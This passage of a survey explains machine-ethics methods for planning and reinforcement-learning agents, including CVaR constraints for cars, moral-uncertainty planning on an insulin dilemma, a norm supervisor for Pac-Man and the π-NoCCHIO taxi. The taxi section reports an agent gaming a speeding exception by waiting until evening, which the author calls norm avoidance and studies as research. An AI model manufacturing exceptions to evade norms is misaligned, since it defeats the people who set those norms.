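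A CVaR limit doesn't fit directly into the linear program because the counts $\mu_{sa}$ record how often each breach occurs on average, but not whether several occur on the same trip. The designer would have to include the penalties accumulated so far in the state. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* describes Sauté RL, which similarly stores the remaining safety budget in the state. With the penalties in the state, the car's next action could depend on the duties it had already neglected. The original duties framework allows this only if the state happens to record them.

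Even a limit on the worst trips doesn't determine who bears the harm. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) therefore combines a maximum acceptable risk with other principles, including priority for the worst-off road user. According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026), a car that minimises risk from its own perspective may increase the risk to others.

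### Letting other drivers merge

In *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, Nashed and colleagues extend the system to represent other people's interests. A *moral community* is the set of agents whose welfare counts. The ethical context now includes a model of each member, which specifies the states that member can be in and how good each state is for them. A system that models every member is *inclusive*, one that models only some is *selective*, and one that models none is *exclusive*. The three frameworks above are exclusive because the car has rules about pedestrians but doesn't represent how a trip affects their welfare.

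The extension makes three further principles possible, each with a tolerance $\tau$:

- **Veil of ignorance:** the philosopher John Rawls proposed choosing rules as if one didn't know one's own circumstances. The developer lists the facts to ignore, such as which lane a driver is in. The value of the car's situation must then be within $\tau$ of the value for any other driver whose situation is otherwise the same.
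- **Golden Rule:** no action may lower the expected value for any other member by more than $\tau$.
- **Act utilitarianism:** the total expected value for all members after an action must be within $\tau$ of the highest total that any action could achieve.

For the last two principles, the system also needs a model of how its actions change other people's situations. The first paper had suggested that utilitarianism might require a nonlinear constraint, but Nashed and colleagues keep the constraint linear by working out in advance which actions fail the test and setting their counts to 0.

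The test scenario is a road where two lanes merge into one. The car has the right of way and can let another vehicle in or continue. Each time step before merging adds a penalty of 1 for a driver, so the tolerance is roughly the number of time steps of delay allowed. Without a moral principle, the car always continues. The table gives the tolerances that lead to each kind of policy, leaving out policies that choose at random.

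| Principle | No moral policy | Always give way | Depends on the state | Always continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | Never | Below 1.80 | 1.80 to 3.80 | 3.80 and above |
| Golden Rule | Never | Never | Below 0.48 | 0.48 and above |
| Golden Rule, with a risk of accidents | Below 0.50 | Never | Never | 0.50 and above |
| Veil of ignorance over lanes | Below 1.69 | Never | Never | 1.69 and above |

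Act utilitarianism always has a solution because some action must have the highest total utility. Nashed and colleagues warn that the resulting policy may be useless, since nothing limits how badly it performs the task. One reason is that the moral community in this test consists only of the other vehicles, so the test ignores the car's own delay, which utilitarians would normally include.

They consider it an advantage that sometimes no policy satisfies the Golden Rule. When a merge might cause an accident and the tolerance is low, the program stops, and the developers have to ask whether an autonomous system is suitable at all. However, this safeguard depends heavily on the tolerance. The program produces no policy at 0.49, but at 0.50 it produces one that never gives way.

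The verdicts also depend on how well the car predicts its effects on others. When Nashed and colleagues replaced the car's prediction model with one that treated every effect as equally likely, both the utilitarian and the Golden Rule car always continued, whatever the tolerance, because cutting in looked no worse than giving way.

Such models take work to build and time to compute. The largest test had 14 vehicles with more than 1,700 states each. Nashed and colleagues think that naming every member makes it harder to forget one. They list cyclists, pedestrians and construction workers among the people a road system affects, but their experiment includes only motorists.

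### Moral worth as reward

*Ethical Markov Decision Processes with Moral Worth as Rewards* (Stojanovski, Bourdache and colleagues, 2024) puts ethics back into the reward but keeps it separate from the task. The designer lists moral values, marks each as positive (such as prudence), negative (such as greed) or neutral, and specifies which values each transition between states promotes or violates. The reward has four parts instead of one: good caused, good undone, harm caused and harm repaired.

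The program first finds the policies that do the least harm and then, among those, the ones that do the most good. It measures harm by

$$\text{harm caused} - \text{harm repaired} + \varepsilon \times \text{harm repaired}, \quad 0 < \varepsilon < 1.$$

The last term prevents a repair from fully cancelling the harm. The paper's example has three policies, and the scores here use $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

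| Policy | Good caused | Harm caused | Harm repaired | Harm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Green | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Red | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2.0 |

The program chooses the blue policy. The red policy comes last even though it does the most good. Without the last term, blue and green would tie. Designers can thus make a harm that the agent repairs count for less without ignoring it, an option that Lindner and colleagues' principles for plans lacked.

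The 2023 version adds the task as a third criterion. In each state, the algorithm finds the least harmful actions, keeps those that do the most good, and only then considers the task. Stojanovski and colleagues used it to rebuild all three original frameworks. Their version of virtue ethics distinguishes intentions from results. A car causes harm if it deliberately leaves an exemplar's path, but only loses some good if it tries to follow the path and fails.

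This method always returns a policy, because some policy must do the least harm, so it doesn't warn the developer when every option is bad. It is also more exposed to the problem of averages than the duties framework, because it treats all values as equally important and adds 1 to the harm for each transition that promotes a negative value. If a designer listed both rudeness and killing as negative values, the method would select a policy that caused one death over a policy with two rude manoeuvres. Stojanovski and colleagues leave a ranking of values to future work.

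Putting the task last can also have a serious drawback, as the blood robot's strict ranking did. In their rerun of the city, the car that followed both kinds of exemplar lost 127.73% of the task's value on the second trip.

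## Whether to steal insulin when outcomes and moral theories are uncertain

The designers of the self-driving car chose one moral principle and required the policy to satisfy it. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2025) considers designers who are unsure which moral theory is right, or whose stakeholders disagree about it. In its method, an ethical decision is a choice among policies when both the outcomes and the right theory are uncertain.

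The example is a dilemma that Jules Coleman discussed in a 1992 book and that Atkinson and Bench-Capon later adapted to machine ethics. Hal, who has diabetes, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and urgently needs some to stay alive. His neighbour Carla keeps insulin at home for her own use, but Hal doesn't have permission to enter her house and take it.

### Two hours without insulin

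In the small version, Hal's regular delivery arrives in two hours. Each hour he waits, he has a 0.6 probability of dying. Taking Carla's insulin has four possible outcomes, and each death has a utility of −10.

| Outcome of stealing | Probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Both live | 0.60 | 0 |
| Hal dies because the insulin isn't enough | 0.15 | −10 |
| Carla dies without her insulin | 0.15 | −10 |
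| Both die | 0.10 | −20 |

The expected utility of stealing is

$$0.6(0) + 0.15(-10) + 0.15(-10) + 0.1(-20) = -5.$$

If Hal waits both hours, he survives with probability 0.4² = 0.16, so the expected utility is 0.84 × (−10) = −8.4. Waiting one hour and then stealing gives −8. A utilitarian would therefore steal at once. An absolute ban on stealing requires Hal to wait both hours, so no policy is best under both theories.

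### Several theories in one model

Kolker and colleagues define a *multi-moral Markov decision process*, which keeps the states, actions and probabilities of an ordinary MDP but replaces the reward with a set of *moral considerations*. Each consideration specifies the type of value it uses, how to judge a single transition, and how to combine these judgements over time and across uncertain outcomes. For utilitarianism, the values are numbers and the program computes their expected sum. For the ban on stealing, the values are "violated" and "not violated", so the designer doesn't have to decide how many points a theft is worth. A policy violates the ban if it has any chance of leading to a theft.

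A moral theory combines one or more considerations with a rule for comparing policies. The designer ranks the theories and may give several the same rank. Hal steals if utilitarianism ranks above the ban and waits if it ranks below. If the two rank equally, because the stakeholders have no preference or are uncertain, the program needs another way to choose.

### Looking back from every possible outcome

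For these cases, Kolker and colleagues adapt a procedure by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. In *Hypothetical Retrospection*, Hansson (2007) objects to maximising expected utility partly because it ignores who bears a risk and whether they consented. He also points out that people rarely defend such calculations after a disaster; a company responsible for an accident, for example, seldom calls it an acceptable part of maximising total utility.

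Hansson instead proposes imagining each way that events might unfold and asking, from that future viewpoint, whether the decision was right given the information available when it was made. This differs from predicting regret. In his example, a factory owner installs an expensive fire alarm in a temporary building. If there is never a fire, the owner can still defend the purchase because a fire was possible. If there is a fire, he may wish he had bought a sprinkler system, but he can defend not buying one because a fire was improbable and the sprinklers would have made other investments impossible.

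The right choice is an option that the decision-maker could defend from every such viewpoint. If none exists, Hansson recommends considering each option from the viewpoint where it is least defensible, and choosing the option that is most defensible in that comparison.

### How one argument attacks another

Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, turned this procedure into a program for single actions, and the 2025 paper extends it to policies. For every possible outcome of every policy, the program creates an argument that it was right to follow the policy, even though it led to that outcome. An argument from outcome $h$ of policy $\pi$ attacks an argument from outcome $h'$ of policy $\pi'$ if, under some moral theory, the answer to both of these questions is yes:

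1. Did $h'$ turn out worse than $h$?
2. Did $\pi'$ have worse prospects than $\pi$ at the time of the decision?

The 2023 paper illustrates this with a choice between an apple and a coin toss that might win a holiday in Hawaii. The winning outcome is an argument against taking the apple, because the holiday is better and the toss had better prospects. Losing leaves a person with nothing, which is worse than an apple, but this does not successfully attack the choice to toss, because the apple had worse prospects. The program therefore recommends the toss.

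If every policy is open to attack, the program chooses the one with the lowest *non-acceptability*. Kolker and colleagues define this in two ways. Their formula multiplies the probability of each outcome by the number of attacks on it, but their diagram of the insulin case simply adds up the probabilities of the attacked outcomes. The second method fits their experimental results if an outcome counts once for each theory that produces an attack on it:

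$$N(\pi) = \sum_{m}\;\sum_{h \,\in\, \text{Att}_m(\pi)} P(h),$$

where $\text{Att}_m(\pi)$ is the set of outcomes of $\pi$ that face an attack under theory $m$.

In the small version, with both theories at the same rank, the outcome where Hal steals and both people live attacks the outcomes where he waits and dies. Waiting therefore has a non-acceptability of 0.84. Stealing has a non-acceptability of 1 because all its outcomes violate the ban, so the program selects waiting. The printed formula gives the same choice, with scores of 0.84 for waiting and 3 for stealing, because all three outcomes of waiting attack each outcome of stealing.

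In other cases, the two methods lead to different choices. In the main example of the 2023 paper, a university library's program can recommend a useful book to a student the night before a test, but only by using other students' borrowing records. One theory values the student passing, and another forbids misusing the records. Without the recommendation, the student fails with probability 0.7, and this is the only outcome of staying silent that faces an attack. Every outcome of recommending the book breaks the rule against misusing records. Adding the probabilities of the attacked outcomes gives 0.7 for staying silent and 1 for recommending, so the program stays silent.

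Counting attacks reverses this choice. The model distinguishes four ways to pass after a recommendation, depending on whether the student uses the book and whether other students find out about the data. There are therefore four attacks on the failure, which gives 4 × 0.7 = 2.8, and two on each outcome of recommending, which gives 2. Adding probabilities is better because the result doesn't depend on how many versions of an outcome the modeller lists.

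Neither method follows Hansson's rule for dilemmas, which compares options by their least defensible viewpoint. Under non-acceptability, an atrocious but very unlikely outcome adds almost nothing to a policy's score.

### A planner with a moral budget

In the first stage, the planner finds every policy that no other policy *dominates*. One policy dominates another if it is better on at least one consideration and no worse on any other. The planner searches outward from the starting state and uses estimates to decide which parts of the problem to explore. For each state and time, it keeps a list of achievable results, such as "Hal −8.93, Carla −1.10", and discards the dominated ones. It ignores the ranking of theories at this stage. In the second stage, it lists the possible outcomes of the remaining policies and compares the policies by argument.

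Many tasks also have a goal that isn't moral. Kolker and colleagues describe an automated investment system that could keep finding good causes to donate to until the business went bankrupt. To prevent this, the designer gives each step a cost and sets a budget for the expected total cost. The planner discards every policy that exceeds the budget, chooses the lowest non-acceptability among the rest, and uses cost only to break ties. This reverses the order used for the self-driving car, where the planner first ruled out policies on ethical grounds and then chose among the rest based on the task.

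The policy has to depend on time as well as on the state. If the investment system always did the same thing in the same state, it would donate either every time or never. With a policy that also depends on time, the system can donate for several rounds and then pursue the goal with the remaining budget.

Like the car's tolerance for neglected duties, the budget limits only an average, so a particular run can exceed it. A deadline may make it impossible to guarantee success, so Kolker and colleagues also accept any policy within the budget that has some chance of reaching the goal, however small.

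### The insulin experiments

In the larger version, Hal's delivery arrives in 200 minutes, divided into 20 steps of 10 minutes. Without insulin, he has a 0.6 chance of dying at each step. If he goes to Carla's house, there is a 0.2 chance that someone catches him and he has to wait under arrest. In the house, he searches for the insulin and can leave money for it. A large sum has a 0.7 chance of covering the cost, and a small sum has a 0.1 chance. Once Carla loses her insulin, she has a 0.1 chance of dying at each step.

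One theory counts only Hal's well-being, and another counts only Carla's. A third bans stealing absolutely, and a fourth permits it with compensation. The table gives expected utilities and the average runtime over five runs on a 2020 laptop.

| Theories | Hal's utility | Carla's utility | Choice | Non-acceptability | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hal and Carla equal | −8.93 | −1.10 | Steal | 0.109 | 44.5 |
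| Carla ranked first | −10.21 | 0 | Wait | 0 | 44.7 |
| Hal ranked first | −8.93 | −1.10 | Steal | 0 | 44.0 |
| Hal and Carla, with the absolute ban | −8.93 | −1.10 | Steal | 0.237 | 59.2 |
| Hal and Carla, with the compensation rule | −8.93 | −1.10 | Steal and leave the large sum | 0.147 | 57.7 |

The non-acceptability of 0.109 in the first row does not come from the risk that Hal steals the insulin and dies anyway, although Kolker and colleagues suggest it does. Stealing gives Hal his best chance of survival, so the second question blocks any attack based on his death. The third row confirms this, since it has the same utilities and Hal's theory still applies, but the non-acceptability is 0.

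The 0.109 must therefore come from Carla's theory. In the set-up, Hal has to survive two steps and avoid being caught to take the insulin, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.128. Carla is then without insulin for 18 steps and dies with a probability of 1 − 0.9¹⁸, about 0.85. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.109.

The same calculation accounts for the last two rows. The absolute ban adds 0.128, the probability of a theft. The compensation rule adds only 0.3 × 0.128 = 0.038, for thefts where the money doesn't cover the cost. (Kolker and colleagues list Carla's theory at a lower rank in the last row, but 0.147 fits only if it has the same rank as Hal's.)

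The first two rows show that stealing achieves little overall. It raises Hal's utility by 1.28, or 12.8 percentage points of survival, and lowers Carla's chance of survival by about 11 points. Kolker and colleagues say that the choice to steal matches intuition because Hal's life is at greater risk. Hal's risk is greater at the start, but if he gets the insulin, Carla will probably die.

Despite this near balance, the non-acceptability of stealing is 0.109 and that of waiting is almost 1. If Hal waits for all 20 steps, his chance of surviving is 0.4²⁰, about one in 91 million. Nearly all outcomes of waiting therefore face an attack, even though Hal would usually have died anyway. The second question is only which policy had better prospects, not how much better they were. If trying to steal saved Hal 1% of the time and killed Carla 50% of the time, stealing would score 0.5 and waiting almost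 1, so the program would still choose stealing.

Kolker and colleagues also ran the planner with a goal of obtaining insulin, a cost of 1 per step and a budget of 18.5. In one run, Carla's theory was the only moral theory. Without a budget, Hal would have waited under this theory, but waiting for all 20 steps exceeds the budget. The planner instead chose a policy that gave Carla an expected utility of −0.77 and had a non-acceptability score of 0. Adding the absolute ban on stealing didn't change that score, because the planner had already discarded the policies that obeyed the ban. The score of 0 means only that no policy within the budget was better, so a reader could mistake it for moral approval.

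The problem has only 286 combinations of state and time, and the planner explored at least 243 of them in every run. Kolker and colleagues expect running time and memory use to grow exponentially on larger problems, because a policy can have exponentially many possible outcomes. They recommend the method for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

### Voting between theories

Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, handle disagreement between theories by voting. Each theory has a *credence*, the probability that it is correct. They want a theory's influence to depend on its credence and not on its units. The simplest approach, adding up the theories' scores weighted by credence, requires a common unit. Without one, a theory that measures harm in units a million times smaller than another's will dominate the total.

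In *Nash voting*, each theory has a separate learning program with a fixed number of votes. At each step, the programs cast votes for or against the available actions, and the agent takes the action with the highest total after each theory's votes are weighted by its credence. Votes can't be reused, so the more a program casts to influence one choice, the fewer it has left for later ones.

Ecoffet and Lehman tested this on trolley problems in a simulated grid. When the agent faced only one choice, each program used all its votes, so the theory with the higher credence won regardless of how many lives were at stake. When the agent faced two trolley problems in a row, the programs learned to save votes for the second if the first involved few people.

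Nash voting also failed to find compromises. In one test, the agent could push a large man onto the track, divert the trolley towards two people, or let it hit a larger group. The scores below assume a group of ten.

| Theory | Push the man | Divert the trolley | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | −1 | −2 | −10 |
| Deontological | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Diverting the trolley is nearly the best option under both the utilitarian and deontological theories, but Nash voting almost never selected it. A second method, *variance voting*, selects it. This method rescales each theory's scores to have a mean of 0 and the same average spread, so that larger numbers don't give a theory more influence. If this is the agent's only choice and its credences in the two theories are equal, pushing scores −0.27, diverting 0.49 and doing nothing −0.21.

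Variance voting has a weakness, because adding an option that scores badly under every theory can change the result. Suppose an agent with a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism diverts a trolley from ten people towards one. Ecoffet and Lehman then add a "doomsday" action with a utilitarian score of −300 and a deontological score of −10. This widens the range of utilitarian scores so much that the difference between one death and ten hardly counts, and the agent does nothing.

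Kolker and colleagues object that voting requires every theory to express its preferences as utilities and to handle uncertain outcomes by averaging. Their own method accepts a yes-or-no ban, but it can't represent being 60% confident in a theory. It also has a similar problem with unwanted options, since a policy the program would never choose can still supply attacks on the others.

### Does moral worth add up?

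The planner assumes that moral worth is *additive*. Roughly, if one step is better than another and one future is better than another, the better step followed by the better future is the best combination. This lets the planner discard a poor continuation without considering what came before it.

The assumption holds for counting deaths, but it can fail when the value of an act depends on an earlier act. For the childcare robot that values equal shares, giving Adam a toy is right if Beth already has one and wrong if Adam already has one. The state then has to record what happened earlier, for example by including how much money Hal has left under the compensation rule.

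Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that choosing an aggregation procedure is a moral decision. The program clearly makes such a decision when it adds up non-acceptability across theories. With the absolute ban at equal rank, thefts contribute 0.128 and Carla's deaths 0.109. A theft therefore counts as much as a death, although no stakeholder has said that it should.

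### When to look back

Hansson wants the evaluation to cover the whole course of events, including the moment when the decision is hardest to defend. Kolker and colleagues include every step when they calculate the worth of an outcome, so a harm still counts if it is over by the end. But they acknowledge that they look back only from the end point. If Hal steals the insulin and Carla survives, there is no loss under her theory. Yet she spent three hours in danger, and the theft would have been harder to defend during that time. The 2023 paper leaves open the related question of whether an agent may ignore unhappiness that it caused and later compensated for.

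None of the theories in the experiment represents Carla's right not to be put at risk for someone else's benefit. Hansson thinks such a right can be overridden, for example when people accept the risks of each other's driving because they all benefit. By that standard, Hal's case for taking Carla's insulin would be stronger if she could take his in an emergency.

The program also evaluates a policy only from the starting state, which can change the result. With the absolute ban at equal rank, stealing scores 0.237 at the start because Hal will probably die before he gets the insulin. Suppose he survives and finds it, and the program compares the options again. Taking the insulin now certainly violates the ban and kills Carla with a probability of 0.85, for a score of 1.85. Leaving it scores about 1, because Hal will almost certainly die. The program would now choose leaving the insulin, even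 though the policy it chose at the start includes taking it.

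## A game-playing agent that must obey norms

In Hal's case, the ban on stealing was one moral consideration among several. Other researchers treat an ethical decision as one that complies with a given set of norms. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues built a supervisor that makes a program obey norms while it plays the arcade game Pac-Man (*A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, 2021). *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022), a journal article on the supervisor, presents it as a contribution to the debate about how to give autonomous agents "the ability to make ethical decisions".

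Pac-Man moves through a maze and eats food pellets while two ghosts wander around. Pac-Man gains 10 points for each pellet and 500 for clearing the maze, and loses 1 point for each time step and 500 for colliding with a ghost. After Pac-Man eats one of two "power pellets", the ghosts become scared for a while, and Pac-Man can eat them for 200 points each. In the "vegan" version, a norm forbids eating ghosts, which lowers the highest possible score from 2,170 to 1,370.

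The agent had already learned to play through reinforcement learning. It had learned a function $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the total future reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and it took the action with the highest estimate. Its rewards were the game's points, so its training did not include the norm.

### Norms as rules with exceptions

The supervisor stores norms in *defeasible deontic logic*. A defeasible rule holds unless something overrides it. The vegan norm is

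$$\Rightarrow_O \neg\,\text{eat(ghost)},$$

where $O$ marks an obligation and the empty left side means that the rule applies in every situation. A designer can add an exception with a *defeater*, a rule that blocks a conclusion without establishing the opposite. For example, a defeater could lift the ban when an orange ghost is right next to Pac-Man. The designer can also rank rules that conflict. A theorem prover called SPINdle accepts an obligation if an applicable rule supports it and every opposing rule either doesn't apply or loses to a stronger one.

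Pac-Man has no action called "eat". It can only move north, south, east or west, or stop. The designer therefore adds *constitutive norms*, which state what counts as what. Moving north counts as eating a ghost if the ghost is scared and is within one cell of the square to the north. For the prover, this becomes

$$\text{scared(ghost)},\ \text{in north range(ghost)},\ O\,\neg\text{eat(ghost)} \;\Rightarrow_O\; \neg\,\text{North}.$$

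Suppose Pac-Man is at column 2, row 3, and a scared ghost is at column 2, row 5. Moving north would take Pac-Man to row 4, one cell from the ghost, so the rule forbids it. Stopping keeps Pac-Man two cells from the ghost, so the rule allows it. The rule is deliberately cautious, since it forbids moving north even though the ghost might move away.

### Filtering the agent's moves

At every step, the supervisor translates the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts into logical facts, and the prover works out which moves the norms forbid. The supervisor removes those moves, and the agent takes the remaining move with the highest $Q$. The designer can change the norms without retraining the agent and look up which rule excluded a move.

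If every move breaks a norm, the supervisor searches for the "lesser evil". It takes each action in turn, supposes that the action is obligatory, and counts the norms that agree and conflict with this:

$$\text{score}(a) = \text{norms complied with} - \text{norms violated}.$$

The agent then takes the action with the highest score and uses $Q$ to break ties. All norms count equally, so the supervisor would allow one serious breach to avoid two trivial ones. Ethan, the aircraft program, avoids this by ranking concerns.

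Neufeld and colleagues tested two learned policies in 100 games each. The "safe" policy had learned to avoid all ghosts, and the "hungry" one had learned to eat scared ghosts. In the "vegetarian" version, the norm protects only the blue ghost.

| Policy and norms | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts eaten per game | Orange ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, no norms | 88% | 1,189 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
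| Safe, vegan | 89% | 1,193 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Hungry, no norms | 87% | 1,504 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Hungry, vegan | 92% | 1,212 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Hungry, vegetarian | 94% | 1,414 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| Hungry, vegetarian, with extra norm | 87% | 1,336 | 0.00 | 0.88 |

The hungry policy is the better test because it had learned to eat ghosts, which the norm forbids. Without norms, it ate 1.70 ghosts per game, worth 340 points. The supervisor stopped it from eating any and lowered its average score by 292 points. The drop was 48 points smaller than the value of the ghosts mostly because the agent won five more games per 100, and a win is worth 1,000 points more than a loss. The lower score therefore came almost entirely from the uneaten ghosts, and the agent otherwise played as well as before.

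### How permitted moves lead to a trap

Like Winfield's consequence engine, the supervisor checks only the next move, so it can't steer Pac-Man away from positions where every option breaks the norm. Suppose Pac-Man is in a narrow north–south corridor at row 3, with scared ghosts at rows 1 and 5. The norm forbids moving north or south but permits stopping, so Pac-Man stops. The ghosts then move to rows 2 and 4. Now every option, including stopping, counts as eating a ghost, and Pac-Man eats whichever ghost its policy prefers. The mistake was entering the corridor, which the supervisor allowed because that move itself broke no norm.

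Neufeld and colleagues found such situations by reading the reports that the supervisor saves after each violation. In the vegetarian game, Pac-Man could also get stuck in a corner, or eat a power pellet just as the blue ghost reached the same square. The ghost wasn't scared until Pac-Man ate the pellet, so the rule didn't apply in time.

They responded by adding the norm in the last row of the table, which forbids Pac-Man from entering four risky places in the maze when a ghost is near. Pac-Man then ate no blue ghosts in 100 games. It also won seven fewer games, a difference that could be due to chance. The new norm makes a step-by-step filter act as if it could look ahead, but only in places where someone has already studied the failures.

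### Duties that follow a breach

All these norms state what to avoid, whereas a contrary-to-duty obligation states what to do after a breach. The logicians Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot based a standard example on rules for holiday cottages: there must be no fence, but if there is a fence, it must be white. A white fence breaks only the first rule, and a red fence breaks both.

A list of forbidden actions can't express this properly. If the list contains "build a fence", it stops an agent from putting one up. But if a red fence is already standing, the agent can leave it red without doing anything on the list. Requiring a white fence everywhere wouldn't fix this, because owners without a fence would have to build one. The second duty has to depend on the state of the cottage, specifically on whether someone has broken the first duty.

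The example can also lead to a contradiction in standard deontic logic, where anything that follows from an obligation is itself obligatory. Let $f$ mean that there is a fence and $w$ that there is a white fence. The two rules are $O\neg f$ and $f \rightarrow Ow$. If there is a fence, the second rule gives $Ow$. A white fence is a fence, so $Of$ follows, which contradicts $O\neg f$.

The second rule is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which leaves the original duty in force and adds another. Treating it as an exception to the first rule would remove the contradiction, but it would also cancel the original duty for white fences, so anyone could put one up without doing anything wrong.

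*Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) addresses puzzles of this kind. ASP, or answer set programming, is a form of logic programming, and a weak constraint is a rule that a solution may break for a penalty. The solver looks for the solution with the lowest total penalty, so it can rank a white fence above a red one while still counting both as breaches. The paper also uses this encoding to build another version of the Pac-Man supervisor and evaluates it on 1,000 games.

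### Building norms into learning

An agent can avoid traps if it learns during training which moves tend to lead to violations. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, Neufeld (2022) moved the supervisor into training and used the theorem prover to determine when to punish the agent. The agent has separate objectives for avoiding violations and for succeeding at its task. Neufeld reports that the method works regardless of the size of the punishment.

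*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) describes a version of this design with two learned functions. $Q_V$ estimates future violations, written as negative numbers, and $Q_R$ estimates future reward. In the strict form of this version, the agent keeps only the actions with the highest $Q_V$, then picks the one with the highest $Q_R$. Suppose a shortcut through the corridor saves Pac-Man five steps but leads to a trap one time in ten. The filter allows the shortcut, and the policy takes it to save five points. An agent with $Q_V$ takes the longer route because it expects 0.1 violations on the shortcut and none on the longer route.

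*Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) extends the approach to more kinds of norm systems with a technique called violation counting. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) adapts the restraining bolt, a method from safe reinforcement learning. A restraining bolt is a monitor attached to a learning agent. It tracks requirements written in temporal logic, which was also used to express the blood robot's values, and adjusts the agent's rewards according to whether events satisfy them. The monitor's record of past events becomes part of the agent's state, so a duty can depend on an earlier breach.

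The original method rewarded the agent for meeting requirements. The 2024 version penalises violations instead, and the fence shows why this matters.

| Outcome | One point for each applicable norm satisfied | One point off for each norm violated |
|---|---|---|
| No fence | 1 | 0 |
| White fence | 1 | −1 |
| Red fence | 0 | −2 |

Without a fence, the rule about colour doesn't apply, so the agent earns no reward for obeying it. An agent rewarded for obeying rules therefore does equally well by obeying the first rule or by breaking it and obeying the second. If breaking a rule created two further duties, such as apologising and paying compensation, the agent could earn more by breaking the rule and then making amends. Penalties rank these choices in the intended order. Neufeld and colleagues report that their method handled contrary-to-duty obligations, exceptions and obligations with time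 limits in case studies.

### A taxi that waits until it may speed

Alcaraz's own system, *π-NoCCHIO*, adds a way to settle whether an exception applies when stakeholders disagree. A panel of programmed advisers acts as the learning agent's conscience, as Jiminy Cricket does for Pinocchio. Each adviser represents a stakeholder, such as a taxi company or the police, and supplies arguments about a norm.

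One norm forbids stopping on the road. The company's adviser argues that the vehicle is a taxi, which would create an exception. The police adviser replies that there is a parking space nearby, which defeats the company's argument, so the norm applies again. If the taxi has stopped on the road, the agent receives a violation signal of −1. The agent needs the advisers only in training, since it learns $Q_V$ and $Q_R$ from their verdicts.

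Alcaraz tested the system on a simulated taxi in a 10 by 10 grid. The norms forbade driving on the pavement, speeding, and stopping on the road. After two million training steps, which took about ten minutes on a laptop, the taxi completed its task without violations and earned 77 of the 79 points possible under the norms.

In a second version, time carried no penalty until the taxi had a passenger. The agent earned the maximum of 140.5 points, again without violations, by waiting until evening to pick up its passenger and then driving fast. The speeding norm had an exception for a taxi running late, and in the model, any taxi with a passenger in the evening counted as late.

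Alcaraz calls it *norm avoidance* when an agent creates the conditions for an exception so that it can do what the norm was meant to prevent. During the COVID-19 lockdowns, for example, some people adopted dogs partly because dog owners were allowed outside. The exception for orange ghosts in Pac-Man would similarly let the agent earn points by seeking them out.

To discourage this, Alcaraz has the agent learn how each action affects the chance that a norm will lapse. The agent is responsible for a lapse if another available action would have made it less likely. If the agent acts against a norm after causing it to lapse in this sense, that counts against the agent, though less than an actual violation.

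The test had six small decision problems. In one, a tram may exceed the speed limit only when it is late, so it can become late by waiting for extra passengers and then speed. An agent that only maximised reward behaved as intended in one of the six. Three versions of the new method did so in four, five and all six.

The most successful version excuses an agent that causes a lapse while pursuing another legitimate goal. For example, a household energy program gives power to its neighbours, which leaves it short and therefore entitled to buy from the national grid. Alcaraz accepts that some people may disagree with this excuse. The six problems were built from the same factors as the definition of norm avoidance, so the perfect score shows that the program follows the definition, but not that people would agree on what counts as avoidance.

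### When a prohibition conflicts with a rescue

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues simulated rescues in which a norm against entering hazardous squares can conflict with an order to rescue a particular person, and that order can conflict with saving others. They ran their five agents on the same 1,000 random maps. Each map was a 20-by-20 grid with five 4-by-4 hazard zones and five victims, each with a deadline of 45 time units.

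In one condition, entering a hazardous square took five extra time units. The agent that followed orders and ignored the norm rescued its assigned victim in 72.6% of runs, compared with 81.3% for the deontic agent, which avoided hazards. Obeying the norm also saved time here, so this comparison can't show what an agent gives up by obeying it.

The second condition removed the extra time. The agent that ignored the norm now always rescued its assigned victim, while the deontic and dutiful agents both succeeded in 81.1% of runs. The agent that avoided hazards but could abandon its assignment for other victims succeeded in 50.7%. The dutiful agent, which makes a detour only if it can still complete the assigned rescue, also saved more people per run than that agent, averaging 1.54 against 1.36.

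The dutiful agent missed nearly 19% of its assigned rescues because of the norm. Five randomly placed zones would cover about 18% of the grid, so in most of these failures the assigned victim was probably inside a hazard zone. When the order conflicts with the prohibition, the agent obeys the prohibition, even if someone dies as a result. A human rescuer might enter the zone and answer for the violation afterwards.

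### Ranked norms in trolley problems

*MoralityGym* tests agents on explicitly ranked norms. It contains 98 problems based on the trolley dilemma, set on grids where the agent has to walk to a lever or a person before the trolley arrives. The agent also earns 100 points for reaching its own destination and loses a point at each step. Some problems have several trolleys and levers, so the agent has to deal with them in a workable order.

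Each norm $N_i$ gives a policy $\pi$ a score $M_i(\pi)$ from 0 to 1, and the overall score is a weighted average:

$$\mathcal{M}(\pi) = \frac{\sum_i w_i M_i(\pi)}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_k = 1, \qquad w_{i-1} = \frac{1}{\beta}\Bigl(1 + \sum_{j=i}^{k} w_j\Bigr).$$

Here $N_1$ is the highest norm, $N_k$ is the lowest, and $\beta$ is the smallest difference that the designer considers significant. With two norms and $\beta = 0.01$, the weights are 200 and 1. An improvement of 0.01 on the higher norm therefore outweighs any change on the lower one.

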